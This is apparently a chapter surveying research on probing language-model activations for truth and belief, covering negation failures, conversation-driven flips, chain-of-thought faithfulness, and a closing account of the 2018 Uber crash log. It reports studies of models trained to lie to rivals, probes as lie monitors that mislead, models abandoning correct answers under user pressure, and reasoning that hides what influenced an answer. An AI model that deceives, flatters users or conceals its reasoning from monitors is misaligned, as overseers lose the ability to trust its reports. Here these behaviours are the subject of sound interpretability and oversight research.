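1. Collect short statements whose truth nobody disputes, half of them true ("Paris is the capital of France") and half false ("Penguins can fly").
2. Run each statement through the model and save the activations at its last word, at one chosen layer.
3. Fit a logistic regression, which finds the direction in the space of activations that best separates the true statements from the false ones.
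4. Check the result on statements that played no part in the fitting.

To score a new sentence with activations h, the probe calculates

score = σ(w · h + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here w is the direction, w · h measures how far the activations lie along it, b sets the zero point, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The probe takes only the activations as input, not the sentence.

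Suppose a model had only two activations per word, averaging (3, 2) for true statements and (1, 1) for false ones. A simple choice of direction is the difference between the averages, (2, 1), with the dividing line through their midpoint, (2, 1.5). A new statement with activations (2.5, 2) scores 2 × (2.5 − 2) + 1 × (2 − 1.5) = 1.5, and σ(1.5) = 0.82, so the probe classifies it as true.

The method also works with thousands of activations. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), Bürger and colleagues classified test statements as true or false with 94% accuracy from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, so information about truth is available well before the model produces a word.

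### The early probes

Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced probes for image-recognition networks. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell used probes to classify statements as true or false, with high accuracy. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann noticed that none of the statements contained a "not". When they added sentences like "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40 and 60%, about the level of chance, even though they had trained the probes on other negated sentences.

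The two-activation model shows how this can happen. Suppose true negated statements average (1, 2) and false ones (3, 1). The probe scores the true ones at 0.18 and the false ones at 0.82, which is backwards. The second activation is higher for true statements with or without "not", but the first is higher for true statements only when they lack "not", and the probe gave more weight to the first. If its builders fit it to true and false statements of both kinds, the averages are (2, 2) for true and (2, 1) for false, the direction becomes (0, 1), and the probe classifies all four groups correctly.

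Real models can behave like this. Researchers often measure a probe by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and 0 means that every false statement scores higher than every true one. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on simple statements without "not" had an AUROC of about 0 on negated statements in layers 4 to 10. In the middle layers, probes trained on the same simple statements worked on both simple and negated ones.

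Collin Burns and colleagues had tried to do without labels altogether in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). Their method, contrast-consistent search, answers each question once with "yes" and once with "no" and looks for a direction along which the two versions get complementary probabilities, p⁺ and p⁻. It minimises

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term makes the probabilities sum to 1, and the second penalises the useless solution of giving 0.5 to everything. But properties other than truth also behave this way. The method first removes the most obvious difference between the two versions, the words "yes" and "no". *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the next most obvious difference may be something other than the model's knowledge.

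Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark gave stronger evidence that a model uses the direction a probe finds. They could make a model treat false statements as true, and true ones as false, by editing its activations along that direction. They also found that the direction could differ even between closely related statements, such as positive and negated sentences about cities. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) uses their statements and method, fitting its probes to 1,600 statements, 400 from each of four sets.

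### Four tests for a belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four requirements for calling a pattern of activations a belief. A pattern can meet each requirement to a greater or lesser degree.

- **Accuracy:** The readings should mostly be right on questions where the model ought to know the answer. Otherwise its beliefs can't help explain its success.
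- **Coherence:** "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same reading. The method should also work on combinations, such as two statements joined by "and".
- **Uniformity:** One way of reading the activations should work for every subject. If truth lies in one direction for cities and in the opposite direction for numbers, the pattern fails.
- **Use:** The model should rely on the pattern when it chooses its output. For example, if researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, it might tell someone going out in the rain to take a newspaper instead.

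A probe can pass one of these tests without having found a belief. Accuracy has to be tested on statements whose truth is beyond dispute, so the test can't distinguish a probe that tracks "true" from one that tracks "true and easy to verify online". A probe could pass the coherence test by tracking a different property, such as "most Westerners believe this". Use is hard to check because better beliefs improve a model's performance at any task, including lying. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that uniformity is partly a convenience for the investigator, since a model could track truth piecemeal, in a way that no single direction captures.

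The evidence is mixed on whether neural networks represent truth in the same way across different kinds of statement. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth worked on the other four in Llama-3.3-70B, but they failed to detect lies told to please a user. A probe trained on all the kinds of statement together did well on all of them.

Herrmann and Levinstein left open how a model's beliefs at one moment should relate to its beliefs at the next. For an agent that has to revise its beliefs, this matters as much as the other four requirements.

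### Readings that flip during a conversation

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tracked probe readings from turn to turn, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. They wrote yes-or-no questions, with "yes" and "no" correct equally often, and paired each question with both answers. They recorded the activations while the model processed the word "Yes" or "No", so they had readings for both the right and the wrong answer. They trained the probe on general questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?"

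They summarised the readings in a margin score:

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

The sum runs over the questions q, φ is the probe's score before σ is applied, a⁺ is the factual answer and a⁻ is the other answer. If "No" scores 2 on the question about sound and "Yes" scores −1, the question adds 3 to the margin. If the two scores are swapped, it subtracts 3. A negative margin means the probe scores false answers as more factual than true ones.

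In a warm-up experiment, the user announced that it was "opposite day" and the model gave two wrong answers as examples. The margin on other science questions turned negative, and the model's accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0% to 11.8%. The probe might therefore have learned which answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one. To find a direction that separated fact from falsehood in both settings, Lampinen and colleagues trained a new probe on questions asked both normally and on opposite day, always labelled with the real facts.

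They then replayed two conversations to Gemma as if it had taken part. In one, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a model extols the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The readings for general facts held roughly steady. The readings for questions about the topic of the conversation flipped, despite the improved probe. Gemma's answers changed in a similar way, as its accuracy shows:

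| Questions | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

The "correct" answer to a question like "Do you experience qualia [subjective experiences]?" is debatable, so the chakra conversation is the better evidence.

A conversation that Gemma took part in had much the same effect as a replayed one. When two copies of a model argued for and against their own consciousness, the readings alternated with the speaker. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun barely changed them. After the chakra conversation, Lampinen and colleagues added an exchange in which the user asks for a review and the model criticises its earlier replies. The margin partly recovered but stayed below zero, and the margin for general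 facts got worse. The margin also flipped in the 12-billion-weight Gemma but hardly changed in the 4-billion-weight one. Contrast-consistent search did worse than the labelled probe, and after a conversation it often scored below chance even on general facts.

Lampinen and colleagues think the model is playing a role rather than changing its underlying knowledge. The back-and-forth argument supports this interpretation, since a model is unlikely to learn and unlearn the same fact every turn. But a technician with a fixed probe would have the same problem under either explanation, because the probe would rate a false answer as factual on the subject under discussion. This fails Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity standard.

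Editing the activations was no more reliable. With no conversation in the context, pushing them along a related direction made Gemma more likely to answer "yes". The same push had the same effect after the consciousness conversation, but after the chakra conversation it made Gemma more likely to answer "no". Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations. They also took the main readings after the answer was in place, so those readings can't show what caused the answer.

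### Playing Darwin

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* describes a case where readings barely changed. The researchers had models play 15 characters, including Aristotle and Darwin, and scored false statements that the character would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves". On their scale, 0 was the average reading for false statements and 1 was the average for true ones.

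Instructions to play a character changed Llama 3.3 70B's answers but had little effect on the readings from its activations. Further training could change the readings more. The table compares training on 300 answers in character, a more thorough "character training", and training on harmful material such as bad medical advice, which can make a model misbehave far outside the subject of that material (emergent misalignment). The last two columns show how often the model maintained a false claim when challenged, and how often it used the claim in its reasoning on a related task.

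| Training | Rise in reading | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The claims in the last row were different and mostly not about historical science. The 0.28 is for the kind of claim that moved most, which denied historical atrocities or praised those responsible. The rows are therefore only roughly comparable. Even so, a model that argues for the aether in Darwin's voice and gives up when challenged doesn't seem to believe in it, and here the probe's result matches the behaviour.

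The probe may partly measure how plausible a statement sounds. Claims that the characters would have believed scored 0.43 after training on answers in character. That was a rise of only 0.05, so they must have started at about 0.38, well above the average for false statements.

It is unclear why a conversation about chakras flipped the readings while instructions to be Darwin did not. The experiments used different models and probes, which may fully explain the difference. Another possible explanation is that the chakra conversation already included the model's own claims about chakras, whereas the instructions gave only a character's identity, era and manner. Running both experiments on one model would help settle this.

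### Truth or the expected answer?

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) shows that the suspicion behind the opposite-day control was reasonable. The experiment is a game in which the model's instructions state a secret value, 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters, whose meanings change every time so that the letter itself reveals nothing.

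Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reward until it lied to every rival, and then fitted a probe for the secret value using only conversations with allies. On conversations with rivals, the probe's AUROC at the final layer was 0.006. A probe fitted to both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the first probe's low score does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

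With allies, the true value and the answer the model is supposed to give are the same every time, so no amount of ally data can determine which of them a probe has learned. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. With rivals the two are always opposites, so for a probe fitted to allies,

AUROC for the expected answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

The probe that scored 0.006 on the truth therefore scored 0.994 on the expected answer. The user's role has the same effect here as the word "not" in the two-activation model.

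The successful probe had about twice as many training examples, which may account for some of its advantage. It may also have picked up a copy of the value stated in the instructions. Jayabahu tested this with another version of Gemma-2-9B, which was instructed to deceive rivals and had to work out the value by comparing the lengths of two queues. A probe did no better than chance up to layer 16 but reached 1.000 in later layers, whereas a stated value was readable by layer 4. This suggests that the probe can read a conclusion the model has computed, though that model lied to rivals only part of the time.

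Someone who refits a probe for each situation could easily mistake a change in the probe for a change in the model. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B various instructions about deceiving rivals. For one set of instructions, a newly fitted probe scored 0.080 on conversations with rivals, while a frozen probe fitted under different instructions scored 0.986 on the same conversations. Both probes had scored perfectly on conversations with allies.

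Even if a probe reads information perfectly, the model may not use that information. Pushing the reward-trained Gemma's activations along the successful probe's direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals truthful. The remedy for aliasing also needs labelled examples of the model lying, which the people monitoring a model may not have until they catch it lying.

### Four signals from one conversation

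*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) compared a probe with three other ways to estimate how sure a model is, using the same conversations for all four. The probe was fitted to predict whether the model's first answers were correct, and then frozen. The other three estimates were the confidence the model stated, the likelihood it gave to the words of its answer, and P(True), the probability it gave to "true" when asked whether its answer was right.

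The table shows how each changed on average when a user followed up on 200 trivia questions put to Qwen2.5-7B.

| Follow-up | Stated confidence | Likelihood | Probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the answer again | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
| Objects and gives a wrong answer | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.26 |
| Objects and gives the right answer | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | 0.00 |

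In the last case, the model's accuracy rose from 59% to 84.5% while its stated confidence fell. An investigator could report that the model had become more confident, less confident or neither, depending on which signal they used.

The probe's score rose when the model switched to the right answer, but also when it repeated a wrong one. On 81 questions that Qwen2.5-7B got wrong twice, the average rise was 0.32, even with probes that had not been trained on those questions. Tran concludes that the probe tracked the answer the model was keeping rather than the truth. When users argued for a wrong answer, the probe's AUROC for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones fell from 0.85 to 0.65. The pattern also held for Llama-3-8B, but it disappeared on unseen questions for four other models.

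These findings seem to conflict with those of Smolin and Wilder, who could predict most of a model's choices from one hidden degree of belief. But their method worked best for highly capable models answering separate prompts about a fixed case. Tran mostly tested models with 3 to 14 billion weights and followed them through a conversation. The signals might agree more closely in a stronger model.

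### Questions whose answers nobody can check

A probe would be most valuable where people can't check the answer themselves. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the general problem of training an AI system to report honestly what it believes, even about things its developers can't observe. They called this problem eliciting latent knowledge. Friedl and colleagues give the example of an agent that answers questions about the weather using measurements from a station that doesn't record sunshine. The agent may be able to infer whether it was sunny, but the developers can't check the answer, so they can't reward the agent for getting it right.

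An answer is truthful if it is true, and honest if it is what the agent considers most probable. A football referee who trusts a linesman's mistaken report and calls a player offside is honest but not truthful. Developers can't normally observe an agent's beliefs, so they reward answers they judge to be true. Friedl and colleagues prove that for a sufficiently capable agent with enough information, the honest answers are exactly the true ones, which seems to support this approach.

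If developers make errors during training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that performs optimally will give the answer they expect instead of its own. Even if they make no errors in training, honesty isn't guaranteed if they would make some elsewhere. Suppose an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or faulty, and every label is right. One agent learns to report whether the code is correct, and another learns to predict what the engineer would say. Both get perfect scores in training. They differ only on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice, which the second agent will call correct.

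The proof assumes that the developers and the agent divide the world into the same variables, that every question clearly refers to one of them, and that the agent is never wrong about what it observes. Dropping these assumptions would probably make the problem harder. The most important assumption is that training doesn't favour some agents over others that perform equally well, but real training may. If it tends to find simpler solutions, and reporting one's own beliefs is simpler than simulating an engineer, then honest agents could be common. The theorem shows that training on behaviour alone can't guarantee honesty under these conditions, but "impossibility" is a strong word for this result because the theorem doesn't estimate how often training fails.

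The result also applies only to training based on the agent's behavior. Friedl and colleagues suggest using feedback from inside the network, and a truth probe could provide it. But the probe needs labelled statements too. If people can check all of them, "true" and "what people would judge true" get the same labels, which is Jayabahu's aliasing problem again. To separate the two, developers would need cases where people were confidently wrong and later found out, such as code that passed an engineer's review and then failed.

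### What the technician may conclude

Suppose a probe gives 0.9 for "The corridor door is closed" while the robot is on its way to the lift. The technician can conclude that the model's activations for this sentence resemble its activations for the true statements in the probe's training set. The technician needs further evidence to conclude that the robot believes the door is closed.

The probe's training set should include cases where truth differs from other properties the probe might detect instead, such as negated sentences and conversations in which the model has a reason to answer falsely. The technician should also test the probe during the robot's current task, on facts about the same doors that someone can check in person. Correct readings for the capital of France would be little evidence that the probe works on those facts, since Gemma's readings for general facts stayed correct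 in the chakra conversation. To compare today's reading with yesterday's, the technician should use the same frozen probe for both, as well as newly fitted probes, as Jayabahu recommends.

A low reading wouldn't show that the robot lacked the information or was hiding it, and a rising one wouldn't show that it had received new evidence. The most direct check would be to push the activations towards "open" and see whether the robot turns back to the corridor. Lampinen and colleagues and Jayabahu tried such pushes only on models that answer questions, with unreliable results, so it isn't clear that a push would work on a robot. (Whether activations reveal anything that the model's own words don't is a separate question.)

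## Do a model's words match what its activations show?

A technician who wants to know whether the delivery robot believes the corridor door is closed can ask it, read the chain of thought it wrote before setting off, or apply a probe to its activations. If the three disagree, the technician can't assume that either the probe or the robot's words are right. The probe may track something other than truth, and ordinary training doesn't compare the robot's words with its activations.

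### When does a model settle on an answer?

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, looked for the point in a chain of thought at which a model's final answer becomes predictable. They used two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, and two sets of multiple-choice questions with four options each. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly tests recall, while GPQA-Diamond consists of hard graduate-level science questions. At many points in each chain of thought, they tried to predict the model's eventual choice in three ways:

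- An attention probe read the activations for all the text so far.
- For a forced answer, they made the model stop reasoning and pick a letter at once.
- Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and named the option it seemed to be heading for, or replied "N/A" if there was no clear sign. Its instructions told it not to solve the question itself.

An ordinary linear probe reads the activations for one word. An attention probe combines those of many words and learns which deserve the most weight. In the version described by Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, the weights are

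weight of word i = exp(q · hᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q · hⱼ)

where hᵢ stands for the activations of word i and q is a direction learned in training. If q · h is 2 for one word and 0 for the only other, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12. The probe averages the activations using these weights and then classifies the average as a linear probe would.

On R1's MMLU answers, the best attention probe predicted the final choice 88.0% of the time, averaged over all positions, compared with 31.9% for the best linear probe. A single word's activations evidently don't hold the answer at every point. An attention probe trained on random labels scored 28.2%, about chance, but this control proves little because a probe can't learn anything about new questions from random labels. The forced answers are a better check because they don't involve a trained probe.

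On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were often correct from the start of the reasoning, and the reader reached similar accuracy later. Boppana and colleagues measured this by comparing how fast each method's accuracy rose during the reasoning. The table gives the average difference between these rates.

| Model and questions | Probe against reader | Forced answer against reader |
|---|---|---|
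| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA | 0.227 | 0.185 |

For R1, the difference almost vanishes on hard questions, but for GPT-OSS about half of it remains. A probe that stayed 20 points ahead of the reader throughout would score zero, so a value near zero doesn't mean that the reader was as accurate as the probe. On GPQA, the probe did stay somewhat ahead. The reader was told to prefer "N/A" to an early guess, which probably widened the gap on easy questions.

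One MMLU question asked what "New World Order" meant. R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe stayed above 90% for one answer from the beginning. On a question about Python, the probe reached 90% for an answer that fits Python 2. At step 38, R1 identified the question as being about Python 3, and both the text and the probe's output changed.

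Boppana and colleagues call the first kind of reasoning performative. They attribute it to training, which mainly rewards correct answers and so gives a model little reason to be brief or to disclose early that it has an answer. Checking an answer at 90% can still be worthwhile, because stopping there in the Python case would have produced the wrong one. On average, though, the later text changed little. Stopping R1 once the probe reached 95% confidence kept 97% of its performance on MMLU and cut the text by 68%.

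A "Wait" or "Actually" in the robot's reasoning is weak evidence that the question was still open, and it doesn't mark the moment when the model's belief changed. In MMLU answers where the probe's reading never fell below 90%, R1 backtracked, reconsidered or announced a realisation in 2.0% of its steps, compared with 4.5% in the other answers. The abstract of *Reasoning Theater* overstates this roughly twofold difference when it says such moments appear "almost exclusively" in answers with large shifts of belief. Their timing was even less informative. R1 reconsidered more often in the ten steps after a jump in the probe's reading on MMLU, but not on GPQA, and the pattern depended on how the researchers defined a jump.

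The split between easy and hard questions may not hold in general. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied nine models on seven sets of reasoning problems and compared the step at which the activations favoured the correct answer with the step at which it appeared in the text. The two agreed on 61.9% of steps, and 58.0% of the mismatches were steps written after the answer had settled. Agreement tended to be worst on the tasks where written reasoning improved accuracy most, so reasoning can apparently be useful without showing when the answer was formed.

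A probe that seems to find a model's final answer may instead be detecting the option the model is about to mention. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested this in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, using puzzles with several candidate answers. Just before Qwen3.5-4B first named a wrong candidate, one probe identified that candidate 96.6% of the time. Another probe, trained to find the final answer, was right 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% by chance.

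On MMLU questions the result was reversed. With Qwen3-8B and an attention probe, the final answer was far easier to read than the next option, even before the model had mentioned any option. This supports *Reasoning Theater* on the kind of question where its gap was largest. It doesn't show that the model had made up its mind, and the forced answers are better evidence of that.

### Beliefs that players don't report or use

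A model may simply remember the answer to an MMLU question, but in a game with hidden information it has to infer what it can't see. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, had Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B play three such games:

- In matrix games, two players repeatedly choose A or B, and their payoffs depend on both choices. The opponent follows a fixed strategy that the model doesn't know.
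- The second game was a simple form of poker with 20 cards.
- In The Chameleon, everyone except one player knows a secret word. Each player gives a one-word clue, and then they vote on who the odd one out is.

Linear probes, applied just before the models chose their actions, were more accurate than the models' reports in four of five comparisons. These were the opponent's strategy, the equilibrium of a matrix game (strategies that neither player would gain by changing alone), the opponent's card and the identity of the chameleon. The models' reports were more accurate on the secret word. Sobotka and colleagues explain that their ordinary probes didn't suit the secret words, which have no natural order as cards do, so for those words they measured how closely the activations resembled each word's representation.

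They also trained a predictor of the same simple kind as the probe on the raw game information in the prompt. It came close to the probe on the opponent's strategy, which mostly requires counting past moves, but stayed near chance on the equilibrium. For the equilibrium, at least, the probe was therefore detecting something the model had computed. Comparing the probes with the models' own reports is less fair, because the probes were trained on hundreds or thousands of games labelled with the right answers, while the models had no such training.

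The beliefs also became less responsive to evidence. Suppose one type of opponent plays A 80% of the time and another type 40%. Each time an opponent plays A, the odds that it is the first type rather than the second should double, whether in round 2 or round 20. Sobotka and colleagues used the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient to compare the models' shifts in belief with those Bayes' rule requires. The coefficient for decoded beliefs fell to less than half its starting value by round 10 in the matrix games and by the third turn in the other two. In the matrix games, Llama's early shifts were about the right size, but its later ones were too small. The coefficient for stated beliefs started lower and also declined.

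Models often chose poor moves even when their beliefs were good. Suppose move A earns 6 if the opponent plays A and 2 if the opponent plays B, while move B earns 3 and 5 in the same cases. A model that gives a probability of 0.7 to the opponent playing A should choose A, which earns 4.8 on average, compared with 3.6 for B and 4.2 for choosing at random. In about 95% of the matrix games, the best move given the model's decoded belief would have earned more than the model's own play. Llama's play closed 34.4% of the gap between random and ideal choices, and choosing the best move given its decoded belief would have closed 96.2% of the remaining gap.

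The same was true of the beliefs the models stated, so failing to report a belief can't be the main reason for the poor moves. Some of the poor moves came from a bias towards the letter A. When A was the best move, the models often gave it a probability above 0.9, but they gave B much less when B was best. The prompt also demanded a single letter with no explanation, so agents that reason before acting may do better. GPT-5.4 mini largely closed the gap in games with two actions, but the gap reappeared in games with three.

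Sobotka and colleagues tried two ways of making the models use their beliefs. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction shifted play as intended in around 70% of matrix-game trials, where chance was 50%, and had less effect elsewhere. Writing the decoded beliefs into the prompt changed the models' choices considerably but didn't reliably raise their payoffs. An accurate record of beliefs can therefore influence the actions of an agent with an explicit belief state without improving them.

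### Right reasoning, wrong answer

A model can also contradict its own written reasoning. In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) asked models a question and then challenged the answer eight times without new evidence. The challenges included doubt, appeals to experts and suggestions of a particular wrong answer. They then had Qwen3-32B, also the main model they tested, report the reasoning's conclusion without seeing the question or the correct answer.

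In one case, Qwen3-32B answered a multiple-choice question about where tonsillar tissue is commonly found. After a single "Are you sure?", its reasoning again reached the correct answer, C, but its reply to the user gave D.

In about half the cases where Qwen3-32B first switched from a right answer to a wrong one, the switch followed correct reasoning (50.7% on general knowledge and 50.0% on harder questions from MMLU-Pro). With its reasoning mode off, the figures were 12.8% and 14.6%. These percentages make reasoning mode look worse than it was, because the model switched less often with it on. On the general-knowledge questions, it switched 67 times with reasoning mode on and 179 times with it off. About 34 of the 67 switches followed correct reasoning, compared with about 23 of the 179. Reasoning mode therefore added about 11 switches that contradicted correct reasoning and prevented about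 123 others.

Since Qwen3-32B was judging its own reasoning, the researchers also had GPT-4o judge 100 of these contradictions. GPT-4o agreed on 86 and named no answer for 13, so some of the reasoning was ambiguous. The effect also appeared in GPT-OSS-20B, though with few cases. It was much rarer in a version of Gemma 4 that wrote its reasoning as part of the reply.

Li, Krishnan and Padman also looked at the probabilities of the answer letters immediately after the reasoning. The correct letter was the most likely one in 84% of the contradictory cases, so it is puzzling that the model then wrote a different one. They suspect that the wrong letter the user suggested interfered, since the failures were concentrated in rounds with such a suggestion.

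Making the model rewrite its answer to match its reasoning introduced more errors than it fixed. On the general-knowledge questions, 13% of the rewrites corrected a wrong answer and 56% made a correct answer wrong, perhaps because the reasoning also discussed the user's wrong option. An operator who sees a mismatch between the robot's reasoning and its answer would do better to check the door than to make the robot rewrite its answer.

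### Hidden knowledge or a badly placed threshold?

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) argues that when a probe outperforms a model's answers, most of the knowledge the model seems to leave unexpressed is already visible in the probabilities it assigns to possible answers.

Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, was given 1,200 logical arguments and asked whether each conclusion followed. Half did, and the rest had one change that made them invalid. The model answered "YES" every time, so it was right half the time. Yet a linear probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, where 0.5 is guessing.

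Villuri and colleagues then looked at the raw scores ℓ that the model gave to its two possible answers:

margin = ℓ(YES) − ℓ(NO)

The model outputs "YES" whenever the margin is above zero. Valid conclusions tended to have larger margins, and the margin alone distinguished them from invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.887. But every margin was positive, and their average was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. If a valid conclusion has a margin of 4 and an invalid one has 2, the margins rank them correctly, but the model outputs "YES" for both.

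Moving the threshold from 0 to about 2.9 raised accuracy from 50.0% to 81.0% on types of argument not used to choose it. Setting the threshold at the median margin worked equally well and required no labelled examples, only the knowledge that half the conclusions were valid. Putting four worked examples in the prompt also raised accuracy to about 81% and brought the average margin almost to zero. Across five models and 90 variations of the prompt, accuracy fell steadily as the margins moved away from the threshold.

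The controls make this a strong reply. The researchers always tested the probe on argument structures it hadn't been trained on. When invalid conclusions used the same words as the valid ones in a different order, its AUROC was still about 0.90. A probe given only the conclusion reached 0.817, which means much of the original signal came from how plausible a sentence sounded.

To rule out that clue, they described an ant's moves on a grid and asked whether the ant ended at a given position. Every false position was the true end of another path, so the position alone didn't indicate the right answer. On long paths, which the model couldn't follow, the probe barely separated true positions from false ones (0.581).

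The threshold doesn't explain the whole gap. The probe's AUROC exceeded the margin's by 0.076 in the smallest model and by 0.008 in one with 8 billion weights, and the difference was larger (0.118) on short ant paths. Moving the threshold also can't fix some failures. When a model with 4 billion weights had to answer with arbitrary letters instead of "YES" and "NO", one arrangement gave an AUROC of 0.03, which means the model ranked the arguments almost perfectly backwards. The threshold doesn't explain the effect of long reasoning either, which raised the smallest model's accuracy to 90.2%. The tasks were artificial and no model had more than 8 billion weights, so it is unknown how much of the gap the threshold would leave unexplained in frontier models.

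The reply applies unevenly to the other experiments. In *Reasoning Theater*, the forced answers were themselves model output, and early in R1's MMLU reasoning they were right more often than the probe when the two disagreed. Anyone who interrupted the model and asked could learn what the chain of thought had not disclosed. In the games, the bias towards A looks very much like a misplaced threshold, and correcting for it might recover some of the lost payoffs. It would also be worth correcting the models' reports in a similar way before comparing them with trained probes.

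### Choosing a window

To find out what the robot believes about the door, the technician should start with its output. They can ask whether the door is closed, compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no", and set the threshold using doors that someone has checked. A probe is worth adding if it does better than this method on the same doors. A probe is also convenient for continuous monitoring because it uses activations that the model already computes, while asking the question needs an extra run each time.

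The robot's stated confidence is a poor guide to how sure it is. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small Qwen models for their confidence as a number, as one of five phrases, and as a choice between answering and passing. The three measures were barely correlated (−0.07 to 0.25). The models gave most questions a number of 90 or higher, yet passed on about a quarter of those questions when a wrong answer carried a penalty. Agreement among ten sampled answers best distinguished right answers from wrong ones, followed by a probe of the models' activations and then by stated confidence. A probe is therefore the better choice only when the robot doesn't have time to generate ten answers.

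Only the chain of thought offers reasons, but it can leave out evidence that mattered. Sarfati and colleagues removed influential articles from the prompt of a forecasting model with 8 billion weights. In 23% of the cases where this had a large effect, the forecast changed but the reasoning did not. Changes in the forecasts correlated more strongly with changes in a probe's readings (0.57) than with changes in the reasoning (0.22). When the researchers inserted fabricated evidence, the reasoning left out its influence only 2.9% of the time. If the robot's reasoning doesn't mention the door sensor, the technician can delete the sensor's report and run the decision again. If the robot now chooses the corridor, the report affected its original decision.

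None of the three windows reliably shows what the robot will do, given how poorly the models in the games acted on both their decoded and their stated beliefs. The technician has to open and close the door and watch which way the robot goes to find out.

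## Who is to blame when an agent acts on a badly revised belief?

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car belonged to Uber's self-driving division, the Advanced Technologies Group. An employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her, but its software kept changing its belief about what she was, and each change made it disregard how she had been moving.

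The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency, investigated the Tempe crash to find ways of preventing others. It does not assign blame. Uber gave the agency the car's log, so this is a rare case in which outsiders can follow an agent's beliefs moment by moment up to a fatal mistake.

### What the car believed

The table condenses the log in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The software used the label "other" for anything it couldn't identify.

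| Seconds before impact | What the car took her to be | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Other | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the left lane, next to the car's own |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other by turns | Nowhere after each change, otherwise along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
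| 1.5 | Other | Nowhere, but already partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane, directly in its path |

The software predicted an object's path from the goal it assigned to that kind of object and from the object's tracking history, meaning the places where the sensors had already detected it. It expected a vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, to continue along the lane. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that the software stopped using the history whenever the object's label changed. Each switch between "vehicle" and "other" therefore made the software treat Herzberg as a new object. An "other" had no goal, so without a history the software expected it to stay where it was.

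Classifying Herzberg as a pedestrian would not have let the software predict her path at once. The software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, and the nearest crosswalk was 380 feet from the crash site. It could project a pedestrian's path from her speed, but only while it continuously classified her as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg that way.

This closely resembles amnesic revision, which discards every old belief after a single contradiction. Learning that the object was a bicycle contradicted the belief that it was a vehicle, but not the belief that it had been moving from left to right, which came from the sensors and didn't depend on the label. A truth maintenance system would have kept the belief about its motion for this reason, and a Bayesian tracker would have kept it too.

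### What her movements implied

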